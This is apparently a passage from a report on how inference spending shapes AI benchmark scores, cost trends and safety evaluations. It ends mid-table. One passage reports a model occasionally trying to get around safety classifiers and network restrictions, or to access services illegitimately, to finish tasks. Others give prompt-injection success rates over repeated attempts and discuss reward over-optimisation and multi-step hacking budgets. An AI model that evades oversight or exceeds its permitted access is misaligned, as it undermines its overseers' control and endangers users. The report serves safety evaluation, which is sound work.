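A July 2026 note from METR sets out the measures that evaluators can use. In its notation, s_A(x) is the score an agent reaches after spending x, and s_H(x) is the score a human reaches after spending the same amount. The inverse, s⁻¹, gives the spending needed to reach a score. To apply the measures to the two agents above, suppose a human engineer saves one percentage point of running time for every $100 of paid work, so s_H(x) = x/100.

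| Measure | Formula | Older agent | Newer agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score at fixed spending ($100) | s_A(100) | 2 | 4 |
| Spending at fixed score (4 points) | s_A⁻¹(4) | $400 | $100 |
| Human work that matches $100 of agent work | s_H⁻¹(s_A(100)) | $200 | $400 |
| Expenditure horizon | largest x where s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x) | $400 | $1,600 |
| Largest saving compared with a human | maximum of s_H⁻¹(s_A(x)) − x | $100 | $400 |
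| Human cost divided by agent cost (4 points) | s_H⁻¹(4) / s_A⁻¹(4) | 1 | 4 |

The same improvement is a doubling on two of these measures and a fourfold gain on the other four.

A score at fixed spending can mislead if the score would still rise with more spending. Some evaluators instead report the score at which the curve levels off, but not every curve does. The spending needed to reach a fixed score has no finite value when a model can't reach that score at any price. This is a serious limitation because McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models improved mainly by solving tasks that older ones could not. Evaluators can also combine score and cost into one number, but only after deciding how much money a point is worth.

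To calculate METR's time horizon, evaluators choose a reference score s̄ for each task and measure how long a human needs to reach it, s_H⁻¹(s̄). The agent passes if it reaches s̄ within a fixed budget. The 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which the agent passes half the time. This method needs only one human measurement per task, but it ignores how far the agent's score is above or below s̄. The horizon also depends on the agent's budget, and AISI found that the trend in horizons was steeper when agents had more tokens.

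A continuous version, the third row of the table, keeps the agent's exact score and finds the human effort that would match it. METR considers this much more statistically efficient, but it requires the whole human curve and works poorly when human scores jump in steps, as they do for a task that a person either finishes or does not.

METR introduced the expenditure horizon in 2026. It is the largest budget at which an agent still does at least as well as a human who spends the same amount. METR applied it to agents that optimize NanoGPT, a small program for training language models. METR thinks that on most tasks, agents currently do better at low spending and humans do better at high spending. The horizon is the point where humans overtake the agent, so it has no finite value if the agent is ahead at every budget.

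The expenditure horizon is also unstable when the two curves have similar slopes. If the agent scores c·xᵃ and the human scores x/100, the curves cross at x = (100c)^(1/(1−a)). For the agents above, a is 0.5, so raising c by 10% raises the horizon by 21%. If a were 0.9, the same increase in c would multiply the horizon by 2.6.

The ratio of human to agent cost can still be used when agents cost less than humans at every score, but it can change with the score chosen. For example, the older agent costs a quarter as much as the engineer for 1 point, the same for 4 points and twice as much for 8.

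### How much progress goes with higher costs

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, measured how much the cost of a given score fell and how much of the progress went with higher spending. They multiplied Epoch AI's token counts for benchmark runs by the lowest prices Artificial Analysis listed at the time, which they recovered from archived web pages. The prices date from April 2024 to November 2025. The largest sample, for the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, has 138 observations of 93 models, with each price change counted as a new observation. The sample for SWE-bench Verified has only 21 observations.

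They first estimated how cost changes when the score stays the same:

log(cost) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · time

The logit of a score p is ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where gains are harder. The fit used only models that no earlier model had beaten on both cost and score. The cost of reaching a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA-Diamond, 11.7-fold on a set of practice AIME problems and 4.7-fold on SWE-bench Verified. The SWE-bench Verified figure is very uncertain, with a 90% interval from a modest rise in cost to a 32-fold fall.

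Better algorithms explain much of the decline. Many companies can host an open model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. Among open models, the cost of reaching a given score on GPQA-Diamond fell 4.6-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a roughly threefold annual fall to algorithmic progress, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

They then reversed the question and estimated how fast scores rose, with and without holding cost constant:

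logit(score) = α + β · time

logit(score) = α + β′ · time + γ · log(cost)

If β′ is much smaller than β, much of the improvement over time was associated with higher spending. On GPQA-Diamond, β is 1.30 a year and β′ is 0.68. The paper therefore concludes that roughly half of measured progress on the benchmark is associated with higher inference prices. Starting from a score of 50%, the faster trend would reach 79% after a year and the slower one 66%.

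The full results are less clear, because the effect depends on which models are in the sample:

| Benchmark | Sample | Observations | Trend per year | Trend at constant cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Cost-accuracy frontier | 53 | 1.30 | 0.68 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Record scores only | 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Cost-accuracy frontier | 13 | 1.10 | 0.89 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Record scores only | 5 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
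| Practice AIME | Cost-accuracy frontier | 42 | 2.60 | 2.20 |
| Practice AIME | Record scores only | 5 | 2.50 | 3.30 |

The "half" comes from models on the cost-accuracy frontier, which includes cheap models as well as the best ones. Among the seven models that set GPQA-Diamond records, holding cost constant made no difference to the trend. Seven observations are too few to rule out an effect, but the paper doesn't show that half of the rise in record scores came from spending. On the other two benchmarks, holding cost constant reduced the frontier group's trend by only 15% to 19%. Cost in these equations reflects the higher token prices of larger models as well as longer reasoning.

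Gundlach and colleagues estimate that running the best available model on these benchmarks became 3 to 18 times as expensive each year. They explain how this can happen while the price of inference falls. If inference becomes ten times cheaper but a 1% improvement takes a hundred times as much of it, a record score costs ten times as much.

### Why the price estimates differ

Epoch AI reports an even steeper fall in the cost of a fixed score. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises Epoch AI's study of five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. The researchers tracked the lowest cost of reaching each score over about three years. It fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The annual fall was 16- to 19-fold in mathematics and 7- to 10-fold in games.

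In early 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on GPQA-Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for about 0.04 cents a question. That drop is much faster than average, partly because costs fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score. They fall about 75-fold a year at first, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability, until competition and better technology lower the price. If so, a launch price may overstate how much computing a record required.

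In *The Price of Intelligence*, Louis Yiven Zhu (2026) found a much slower decline using a price index, the kind of measure that statistical agencies use for inflation. The index covers the list prices of models at all levels of ability. Zhu estimated each model's ability from its scores on up to 64 benchmarks, then calculated how the price per token changed for a given level of ability. The index fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. The prices of individual models fell by only 7% a year. Nearly all of the index's decline came from new models that offered more ability at similar prices, and half of the decline came in two months. The index did not fall from January to July 2026.

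The first version of this study also reported a result for the price per completed task. Zhu withdrew that result in November 2026 because the data could not support it. Artificial Analysis had measured the number of tokens per task only once, in July or August 2026, and Zhu had applied those counts to every earlier month. Zhu calculated the trend in three ways; two showed a rise and one showed a fall, but all three were consistent with no change. The data also included only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch AI's study over the same months, so they can't be used to test the 13-fold figure.

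Most of these estimates can be true together because they hold different things constant:

| Estimate | What stays the same | Annual change |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye | The score, reached by the cheapest route | Cost falls 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | The score, among models on the cost-accuracy frontier | Cost falls about 5- to 10-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Only the rank, since the model is always the current best | Cost rises 3- to 18-fold |
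| Zhu | Estimated ability, averaged over models on sale | Price per token falls 40% |
| Zhu | The model itself | Price per token falls 7% |

Suppose the best model this year scores 70% for $1 a question. Next year a small model scores 70% for 10 cents, while the new best model scores 85% for $5. The cost of a 70% score has fallen tenfold, and the cost of the best score has risen fivefold. If the new best model charges the same price per token as the old one but uses five times as many tokens, someone who compares only their price lists will see no change.

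These definitions may not explain the whole gap. Zhu also tracked the cheapest model above a fixed level of ability, which is closer to Epoch AI's approach. The price per token of the cheapest model fell by 37% or 57% a year, depending on the level, compared with 92% for a 13-fold fall. Differences in tokens per question, benchmarks and dates could explain the rest, but nobody has shown that they do.

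If models saw benchmark questions in training, the price of a given level of ability could also seem to fall faster than it does. Zhu could check nine benchmarks for this problem, and six showed signs consistent with it. Removing those six left the ranking of models almost unchanged, but it reduced the estimated annual price decline from 59% to 32% when Zhu treated the ability estimates as exact. Any study that tracks the cost of reaching a fixed score on a public benchmark could have the same problem, because a small model that has learned the answers can reach the score at low cost.

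### Larger tasks or more spending on the same task

A higher bill per task may only mean that the tasks are larger. Redwood Research uses a diagram with made-up data to distinguish larger tasks from heavier spending on the same task. It plots time horizon against budget, both on logarithmic scales. The line for human workers is straight because a task that takes twice as long costs twice as much in wages. A model's curve starts out roughly parallel to this line, at a lower cost, and later flattens. The curves for better models stay straight further before flattening, and these models are also somewhat cheaper.

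A second diagram replaces the budget with the model's cost as a share of the human cost of the same task, which makes the straight part of each curve almost vertical. A new model that completes longer tasks at the same share of human cost is doing larger tasks. Redwood Research uses the term "inference scaling" only for gains from raising that share.

Suppose an engineer costs $100 an hour and an older model completes one-hour tasks for $5 each. If a newer model completes four-hour tasks for $20 each, it costs four times as much per task, but both models cost 5% as much as the engineer. If the newer model instead cost $200 per task, it would cost 50% as much as the engineer and 40 times as much per task as the older model. A factor of four would come from the larger task and a factor of ten from higher spending on the same amount of work. Another tenfold increase in that spending would make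 the model five times as expensive as the engineer, whereas task size could continue to grow.

Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 came from larger tasks, with exceptions such as gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably relied on much higher spending relative to human cost.

### Ord's case that spending drives the gains

Toby Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, compared Anthropic's reasoning model Claude Sonnet 3.7 with an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 3.5, which he assumed was its base model. He first measured how much better the reasoning model was when it used as many tokens as the base model. He credited this part of the gain to reinforcement learning and the rest to longer reasoning:

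| Benchmark | Gain at equal tokens | Further gain from more tokens | Share from more tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Practice AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH, the longer reasoning used up to 30 times as many tokens. Both models answered the same questions, so this increase also counts as inference scaling under Redwood Research's definition.

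The percentages depend on comparing the models at the base model's token count, as in the $100 comparison at the start of this section. Ord acknowledges that reinforcement learning taught the model to use longer reasoning productively. If the base model had gained nothing from 30 times as many tokens, a comparison at the higher count would have credited the whole 34-point gain on MATH to training. The table is good evidence that users pay for most of the improvement each time they ask a question, but it doesn't show that training contributed little. It also covers only one pair of models.

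Two months later, Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* examined longer tasks. He defined an agent's hourly cost as the cost of completing a task at the agent's 50% time horizon, divided by that horizon. If the horizon and the cost of completing such a task both triple each year, the hourly cost stays the same and the agent remains as competitive with human workers as before. Ord and Redwood Research agree on what to measure but disagree about how it has changed.

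Ord used a METR chart of time horizons against cost to find two points for each agent: the one with the lowest hourly cost, and the one where 10% more spending added only 1% to the horizon. The lowest hourly costs ranged from 40 cents for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for o3, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. Costs rose steeply near the limit of each agent's ability. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour for 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour for two-hour tasks. o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half, where it would fail half of the tasks.

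Agents with longer horizons generally had higher hourly costs. Ord considers this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially and that METR's trend partly reflects an unsustainable growth in spending. He also notes that the chart covers few models and that METR estimated some OpenAI costs from those of o1, so the true costs could be several times lower. This matters because the expensive cases, o3 and GPT-5, are both OpenAI models.

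The calculation also tends to overstate hourly costs. METR fits a time horizon to results on tasks of many lengths, so successes on very long tasks can raise it. Suppose an agent solves one-hour tasks for $1 each and some four-hour tasks for $10 each, and its horizon reaches 1.5 hours only when the budget covers the four-hour tasks. Dividing $10 by 1.5 hours gives $6.67 an hour, but the agent never spent more than $2.50 per hour of human work.

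A better test would measure the cost of running each agent on tasks close to its horizon and compare it with the cost of paying humans to do the same tasks. Redwood Research's diagrams can't provide this evidence because their numbers are invented. The study by McFadyen and colleagues gives some support to Redwood's view, because newer models solved more tasks and often used fewer output tokens per solved task. For agents, larger tasks are therefore probably the more important reason for higher bills. Ord's account fits better for reasoning models on short exam questions, since the questions stayed the same while token use rose sharply.

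### Whether a high price matters if it soon falls

Ord also argues that the dependence on inference will continue. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he estimates from OpenAI's benchmark data that reinforcement-learning compute typically has to increase 10,000-fold to match the gain from a 100-fold increase in inference compute. He expects training increases of that size to become impractical soon, which would leave longer reasoning as the main source of further gains from this kind of training.

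Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the evidence on reinforcement learning is thin and that the cost of a given ability falls quickly. On this view, what matters is that a model can do a task at all, because a result that is expensive now will soon be cheap.

The price studies give a rough idea of how long that takes. A result that costs a hundred times too much to be useful would become affordable in about 22 months if costs fell 13-fold a year, or in about 33 months at the 5.3-fold rate that Gundlach and colleagues found for GPQA-Diamond. The wait could be shorter for a new record, since costs fall fastest at first. Expensive results therefore help predict what AI will be able to do cheaply in three years.

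The reply is less convincing for long agent tasks. The evidence for rapid price declines comes mostly from exam questions and games, and the estimate for SWE-bench Verified is too uncertain to show any decline. Future price declines also don't help a company that needs the work done this year. Nor do they help people who always need the best model available, because the cost of record-setting runs has been rising.

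A record score set with a large budget also doesn't show that the newest model made the result possible. An older model might have reached the same score with the same budget, in which case the improvement came from higher spending. Finding out requires running the older model with the newer one's budget.

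## Safety and alignment results that depend on the number of attempts

A safety result can also improve without any change to the model. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 5% of its answers. Its developer adds a filter that catches 80% of the violations and passes every good answer. Whenever the filter rejects an answer, the system draws a new one. Of all the answers drawn, 95% are good and pass, 1% are violations that pass (5% × 20%), and 4% are violations that the filter rejects. Violations therefore make up 0.01 / 0.96, or about 1%, of the answers that users see.

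The system removes most of the violations with only about 4% more draws, but the filter itself also uses compute. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that monitoring its most advanced models takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored, although that system alerts staff instead of drawing a new answer.

### When a filtered result misleads

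The improvement is real for anyone who uses the model with the filter, but the developer misleads readers by crediting it to training. Suppose one training method leaves violations in 5% of answers and another in 2%. If only the first developer tests with the filter, the published rates are 1% and 2%, and the worse method appears to leave half as many violations. The same filter would reduce the second model's rate to 0.4%.

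The result also misleads anyone who runs the model without the filter, for example after downloading its weights. Companies sometimes sell one model with different levels of protection. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos. A low rate of harmful answers from Fable would show that the model and its safeguards work well together, but Mythos could have a much higher rate.

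The 1% figure also assumes that violations are spread evenly over questions. Suppose instead that the model always breaks the rule on 5% of questions and never on the rest. Every redraw on those questions produces another violation, so with unlimited redraws the filter eventually misses one. Users still see violations on 5% of questions, and the filter only raises the average number of draws on those questions to five. The rate falls to 2.4% if the system refuses to answer after three rejections, and to 1% if it refuses after the first. A developer who reports a filtered result should therefore state what the system does after a rejection and how the violations are distributed over questions.

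### Choosing the answer with the highest reward

A developer can also use best-of-n with a reward model that scores qualities such as helpfulness or harmlessness. Researchers measure how far the selection moves a model's output with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D = Σ q(y) · log(q(y) / p(y))

Here p(y) is the probability that the model gives answer y on a single draw, and q(y) is the probability that the system returns y after selection. The divergence is zero if selection leaves these probabilities unchanged. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

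For best-of-n, the divergence is at most

log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula comes from ranking all possible answers by reward, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The rank u of a single draw is equally likely to be anywhere in that range. The rank of the best of n draws has density n·u^(n−1), since any of the n draws could be the best and the other n − 1 must all rank lower. The divergence is the average of log(n·u^(n−1)) over the selected answers. Log u averages −1/n over those answers, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 16, this is 2.77 − 0.94, or 1.84 nats. The divergence grows slowly with n, to 3.6 nats at n = 100 and 5.9 at n = 1,000.

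This calculation assumes that no two draws ever tie. When a model has only a few possible answers, repeated draws often produce the same one, and selection changes less. If a model gives one of two answers with equal probability, the best of 16 draws is almost always the better answer, but the divergence is only log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula is therefore an upper bound. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) considers estimating the divergence from the original probability ε of each selected answer:

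log((1 − (1 − ε)^n) / ε)

This estimator gives the correct value of 0.69 nats for the two-answer model. For long answers, where any exact text is very rare, it gives close to log n, which is too high by (n − 1)/n. The paper proposes a different estimator to correct this error.

The divergence measures how much the output changed, not whether it improved. A selector that always picked the longest answer could change the output as much as one that picked the safest. Reward models also make mistakes, and drawing more answers makes the system more likely to select one that the reward model overrates. Researchers call this over-optimisation. Suppose 0.1% of a model's answers are harmful but sound so helpful that the reward model scores them above all others. The system returns such an answer 0.1% of the time with one draw, 1.6% with 16 and 63% with 1,000. The average reward rises throughout, so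 a developer who tracked only that score would think the system was steadily improving. Independently checking the selected answers at each n the developer might use would reveal the problem.

Training against the same reward model is the main alternative to selection, and it carries the same risk. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) compares the two in theory. It considers the best model that reinforcement learning could produce within a divergence of Δ nats from the original model, and compares it with best-of-n at n = e^Δ. Best-of-n then diverges from the original by less than Δ, so its average reward can't exceed that of the ideal trained model. Selection also needs exponentially more draws as Δ grows. At 10 nats, it needs about 22,000 draws per answer, while a trained model needs one.

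That comparison holds the divergence equal rather than the compute, and real training may fall short of the ideal. Direct tests of best-of-n against trained alignment at a matched budget are hard to find. Matching the budgets is difficult partly because training is a one-time expense, while best-of-n adds to the cost of every answer. Suppose training costs $50,000 and each answer costs one cent to generate. Best-of-16 adds 15 cents per answer, ignoring the cost of the reward model, so training becomes cheaper after about 333,000 answers. A developer with a million users would probably train the model, while a researcher who needs a few thousand good answers would do better with best-of-n. To compare the two fairly, researchers have to state how many answers share the training cost.

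### When an attacker keeps trying

An average violation rate describes the experience of ordinary users, but an attacker may need only one success. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − 0.99^k, which is about 10% for ten attempts and 63% for a hundred. This is the same pass@k calculation as earlier, but here a higher score is worse.

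As with tasks of uneven difficulty, repeated attempts succeed on fewer targets than the formula predicts when no attempt works on some of them. The table compares two systems, each with a 1% success rate for a single attempt. In the second, each attempt has a 10% chance of succeeding on one target in ten and never succeeds on the rest.

| Attempts | All targets equally weak | One target in ten is weak |
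|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 6.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 10% |

An attacker who learns from each failure can also do better than the formula predicts. Developers therefore need to measure the success rate at several numbers of attempts, instead of measuring it at one and calculating the rest.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the testing and safety document published with the model in February 2026, gives success rates for prompt injection by number of attempts. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in text that an agent reads while working. VentureBeat reports the results for an agent that operates a graphical interface, with extended reasoning switched on. Without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks succeeded within 200 attempts. With safeguards, 57.1% succeeded within 200 attempts.

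If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, 86% of the attacks would have succeeded within ten attempts. More than a fifth still failed after 200, so the agent was much more vulnerable in some cases than in others. The safeguards reduced the success rate after 200 attempts by about a quarter, which is useful but far from enough to stop a persistent attacker. A reader who saw only the 17.8% would have little idea of either result.

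The same model had an attack success rate of 0% over 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, even without extra safeguards. This is a strong result, but if the test consisted of 200 independent attempts in total, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5% at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. The evidence would be stronger if the test covered many different cases with 200 attempts at each.

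Small rates can add up even without an attacker. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that its monitoring of internal use caught the model occasionally trying to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions and, more rarely, trying to access a service illegitimately, all to finish the user's task. These cases occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored completions, but an agent may produce a hundred completions during one long task. If the cases were spread evenly, up to 1% of such tasks would include one. A company could therefore judge the risk of using such an agent better from a rate per task than from a rate per completion.

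### Whether longer reasoning makes a model harder to attack

Longer reasoning gives a model more opportunity to notice that a request breaks its rules. In early evidence for this idea, Zaremba and colleagues (2025) showed that more inference compute made large proprietary reasoning models more robust (harder to manipulate into breaking their rules). Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found the same benefit in smaller open models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, when they controlled how long the models reasoned.

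They also found that the benefit depends on the attacker seeing only the final answer. When the attacker could also read the reasoning, more inference compute consistently made the models less robust. This may be because each additional reasoning step is another chance to write something harmful. If each step had an independent 0.1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful step would be about 10% over 100 steps and 63% over 1,000, even if the final answer were always a refusal.

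Hiding the reasoning only partly removes the problem. Wu and Xiang discuss models that use tools while they reason, and attackers who extract the hidden text. An agent can cause harm through a tool before it reaches a final answer, so a test that grades only the answer could miss that harm.

The benefit also depends on how the model was trained. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that inference compute helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data, because the model can then apply its safety instructions much as it would to an ordinary input. If the input is too unfamiliar, more reasoning does little. The paper predicts that extra compute will help most in models that are already robust, such as those trained on examples of attacks.

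The experiments fit this prediction for several kinds of model, including open models and models without reinforcement learning. They also covered attacks on images by an attacker with full access to the model's internals. When the researchers limited how much the attacker could change the input, less robust models began to benefit from extra compute too. A developer therefore can't expect longer reasoning to make up for weak safety training.

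The Opus 4.6 agent with extended reasoning was much easier to attack than the one in the coding environment, but it also had a different interface and different tasks, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning either. To measure that effect, a developer would have to repeat the same attacks at several levels of reasoning effort and leave everything else unchanged. The report should also state whether the attacker could see the reasoning, since that can reverse the result.

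### Which budget to use for dangerous abilities

Tests for dangerous abilities are meant to show what a model could do for someone who wants to cause harm, so evaluators have to decide how much this person would spend. At AISI's average cost of around $10 per hacking attempt, a criminal group with $100,000 could pay for about 10,000 attempts. If one attempt in a thousand succeeded, the group could expect ten successes, but an evaluator who made ten attempts would see none 99% of the time.

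Brown's proposal that safety frameworks account for realistic heavy use would change when companies test their models. For example, Google's Gemini 3 has a mode called Deep Think that spends much more compute on each answer. If outsiders could achieve similar performance by calling the ordinary model many times and combining the answers, most of the added risk was already present when Google released the ordinary model, and a safety test at the launch of Deep Think would come too late to prevent it. Under Brown's approach, Google would test the ordinary model with a large inference budget before releasing it.

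Testing the ordinary model at a high inference budget reduces the chance of a surprise, but it does not replace testing a mode like Deep Think itself. The developer may have trained the mode further or built a better way of choosing among answers than outsiders could. The mode also lets people who could never build a system of cooperating agents use a lot of inference compute by choosing an option from a menu. This matters most when the concern is what a beginner could do with the model's help.

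Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a new full assessment of a later version of a model if that version performs materially better and Google believes the improvement could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. Google checks for such improvements when a round of post-training ends. A mode that only gives the same model more time to think might involve no new training, so the check would be more reliable if a large increase in inference compute also triggered it.

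Evaluators should set the budget for attempts by estimating how much a particular attacker could spend, what feedback they would get, and how many times they could fail before having to stop. There are good arguments against an unlimited budget, though they don't justify a small one. A common objection is that almost any ability appears if the tester spends enough. A model that guesses at random will eventually guess correctly, and a group with $10 million could hire human experts instead. The number of attempts also overstates the danger when attackers can't recognise a success, or when each failure alerts the people defending the target.

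The budget can greatly affect whether an agent completes a multi-step attack. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, and an agent has a 95% chance of completing each one. Without retries, it completes the whole attack 19% of the time. If it can notice a failed step and try it once more, its chance of completing each step rises to 99.75%, and its chance of completing the attack rises to 92%. A token limit that leaves no room for those retries would understate the agent's capability.

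The AISI study by Folkerts and colleagues, published in March 2026, found that models' results on multi-step attacks in simulated networks depended on the compute budget, with no plateau. AISI now tests leading models at several budgets, including very large ones for the hardest tasks. It is also trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether more compute still lets a model complete new tasks. If a model fails a task at a budget where more compute no longer helps it complete new ones, it probably lacks the ability.

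The right budget probably differs between dangers. AISI finds the largest gains from extra compute in tasks such as hacking and programming, where agents can check their own work, and expects smaller gains where feedback is missing, delayed or unreliable. A model that helps with laboratory biology may have to wait days for an experiment's result, and more tokens won't shorten the wait. The right budget also changes as prices fall. At the rates in the price studies described earlier, an ability that costs a hundred times what an attacker can afford today could become affordable in two to three years, so an assessment at one budget should include its date.

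### What the companies' frameworks require

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an overview of AI companies' own safety rules, lists twelve companies with provisions on accountability but only seven with provisions on capability elicitation, which means trying to get the best performance out of a model during a test. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are among the seven, but a provision on elicitation doesn't necessarily set a budget for it.

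OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) comes close to requiring that models be tested with a lot of inference compute. OpenAI aims to approximate everything an attacker could get from the model, so it tests a version that almost never refuses, using the highest-capability settings and the best available scaffolds. It treats any single round of testing as a lower bound because scaffolds and other techniques keep improving. However, the framework's passage on testing gives no number of attempts, tokens or dollars, so a test at the highest setting could still use far less compute than an attacker who runs the model a thousand times at that setting.

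The missing budget also affects the thresholds. OpenAI counts a model's hacking ability as Critical if, for example, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. A model that needed $500 for each flaw and one that needed $5 million could both meet this definition, although far more attackers could afford the first. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level, given the right tools and access. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had said it would revise the framework to reflect more capable models. That revision would be a good opportunity to add costs to the definitions.

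OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers legal requirements such as the EU AI Act and, unlike the Preparedness Framework, depends on compute thresholds set in law. The Act's threshold for the most powerful general-purpose models counts the compute used in training, so using a thousand times more compute for inference doesn't move a model across it. A legal threshold of this kind therefore can't replace a test at a high inference budget.

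Of the three companies, Google refers to inference compute most directly. It seeks to test each model with appropriate scaffolding and inference compute, so that the results reflect the systems people are likely to build with the model. This is the right principle, but "appropriate" leaves the amount to Google's judgement. Google also recognises that other groups may put much more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than its own testers do, so it calls for conservative tests. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect others to try harder than it does, and where it may also rely on how much its models speed up its own work.

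Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets no inference budget. An early version included a rule about using 1% of compute for elicitation. Anthropic replaced it in October 2024 with a general requirement to match the efforts that attackers would probably make, because it had found that specific methods could become outdated. A fixed percentage would be a poor guide to how much compute an attacker might use, but outsiders cannot easily check a general requirement unless Anthropic also publishes the budget it used for each test.

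Two of the thresholds in Anthropic's current policy imply an amount of money. One concerns AI that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. If an engineer costs $100 an hour, a model that costs up to $500 to do the same work would still be competitive. The other threshold concerns new chemical and biological weapons. It assumes a well-resourced team, and Anthropic's example is a programme with millions of dollars available. A test that stopped each attempt at $10 would be a poor guide to what such a team could achieve, unless the evaluator had shown that further spending made no difference.

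## Checking what a published score discloses

Readers can tell whether a higher score comes from a better model or from more inference compute only if the evaluator reports how they ran the test. Many benchmark papers leave this out, and launch announcements often put it in footnotes.

### What benchmark papers leave out

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, started from two reports whose SWE-bench Verified scores for nominally the same model differed by about ten points. They spent an afternoon reading both reports and the benchmark's code and still couldn't decide which to cite. The two reports had used different scaffolds, and the official scaffold had changed in the meantime.

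They then audited twelve papers that introduced well-known benchmarks, eight for agents and four older ones with fixed questions. For each of five fields, a paper got 1 for full disclosure, 0.5 for partial and 0 for none. Its overall score is the average of its scores on the fields that apply to it.

| Field | What it covers | Agent papers | Older papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Benchmark version, subset, grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
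| Harness | Scaffold, tools, stopping rule, environment | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Inference settings | Model, sampling, attempts per task | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | Tokens, dollars or time | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failures | Number of failures of each type | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Overall | | 0.38 | 0.66 |

AgentBench had the highest score of the agent papers, 0.70, partly because it counted failures by type. SWE-bench and GAIA had the lowest, 0.20.

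These results come from a pilot study in which one auditor read twelve papers once. Moghadasi and Ghaderi say that a second auditor could reasonably change two or three of the marks. The zero for cost is also slightly too harsh. The auditor scored OSWorld and MLE-bench from only their abstracts and code repositories because the web versions of the papers failed to load. The full MLE-bench paper does report token use, about 128 million input and 15 million output tokens for one run of its 75 competitions with o1-preview. AgentBench reports the number of model calls, which the auditor considered worth half a mark but scored as zero.

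The older papers' lead on cost is also partly due to inconsistent scoring. MBPP got full marks for reporting training compute, while SWE-bench got none for the same kind of information. Without MBPP's mark, the older papers would average 0.59 instead of 0.66. The main finding holds even with these corrections, because inference cost is still the field that agent papers report least. But all eight date from 2023 and 2024, so they don't show how developers report scores today.

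The audit found omissions but no false statements. Moghadasi and Ghaderi therefore expect automatic record-keeping to help more than stricter peer review. They wrote patches of about 30 lines that make two open-source agents save the settings and costs at the end of each run.

*Autonomous Research Agents*, an August 2026 survey, found a similar gap in AI systems that do scientific research. Of 24 systems, 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run. The survey lists the accounting of inference budgets as a separate reporting gap and checks whether developers disclose how they selected their results.

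A research agent's scientific claims should include its budget, because a larger budget gives it more chances to find a false positive. Suppose an agent tests ideas that don't work, and each experiment has a 5% chance of looking like a success. After 20 experiments, the chance of at least one apparent success is 64%. A paper that described only the apparent success would look convincing, but a reader who knew about the other 19 experiments would ask for a replication.

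### Three disputed scores

In December 2023, Google announced that Gemini Ultra had scored 90.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Google compared this with GPT-4's 86.4% and presented Gemini as the first model to beat human experts, who scored 89.8%. Small labels under the two models' scores indicated different test methods. GPT-4 answered each question once, after seeing five example questions. Gemini wrote 32 worked answers to each question. If enough of them agreed, the system used the majority answer, and otherwise it used the model's single most likely answer without any working.

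Google's technical report also gave the results for equal methods:

| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five examples, one answer | 83.7% | 86.4% |
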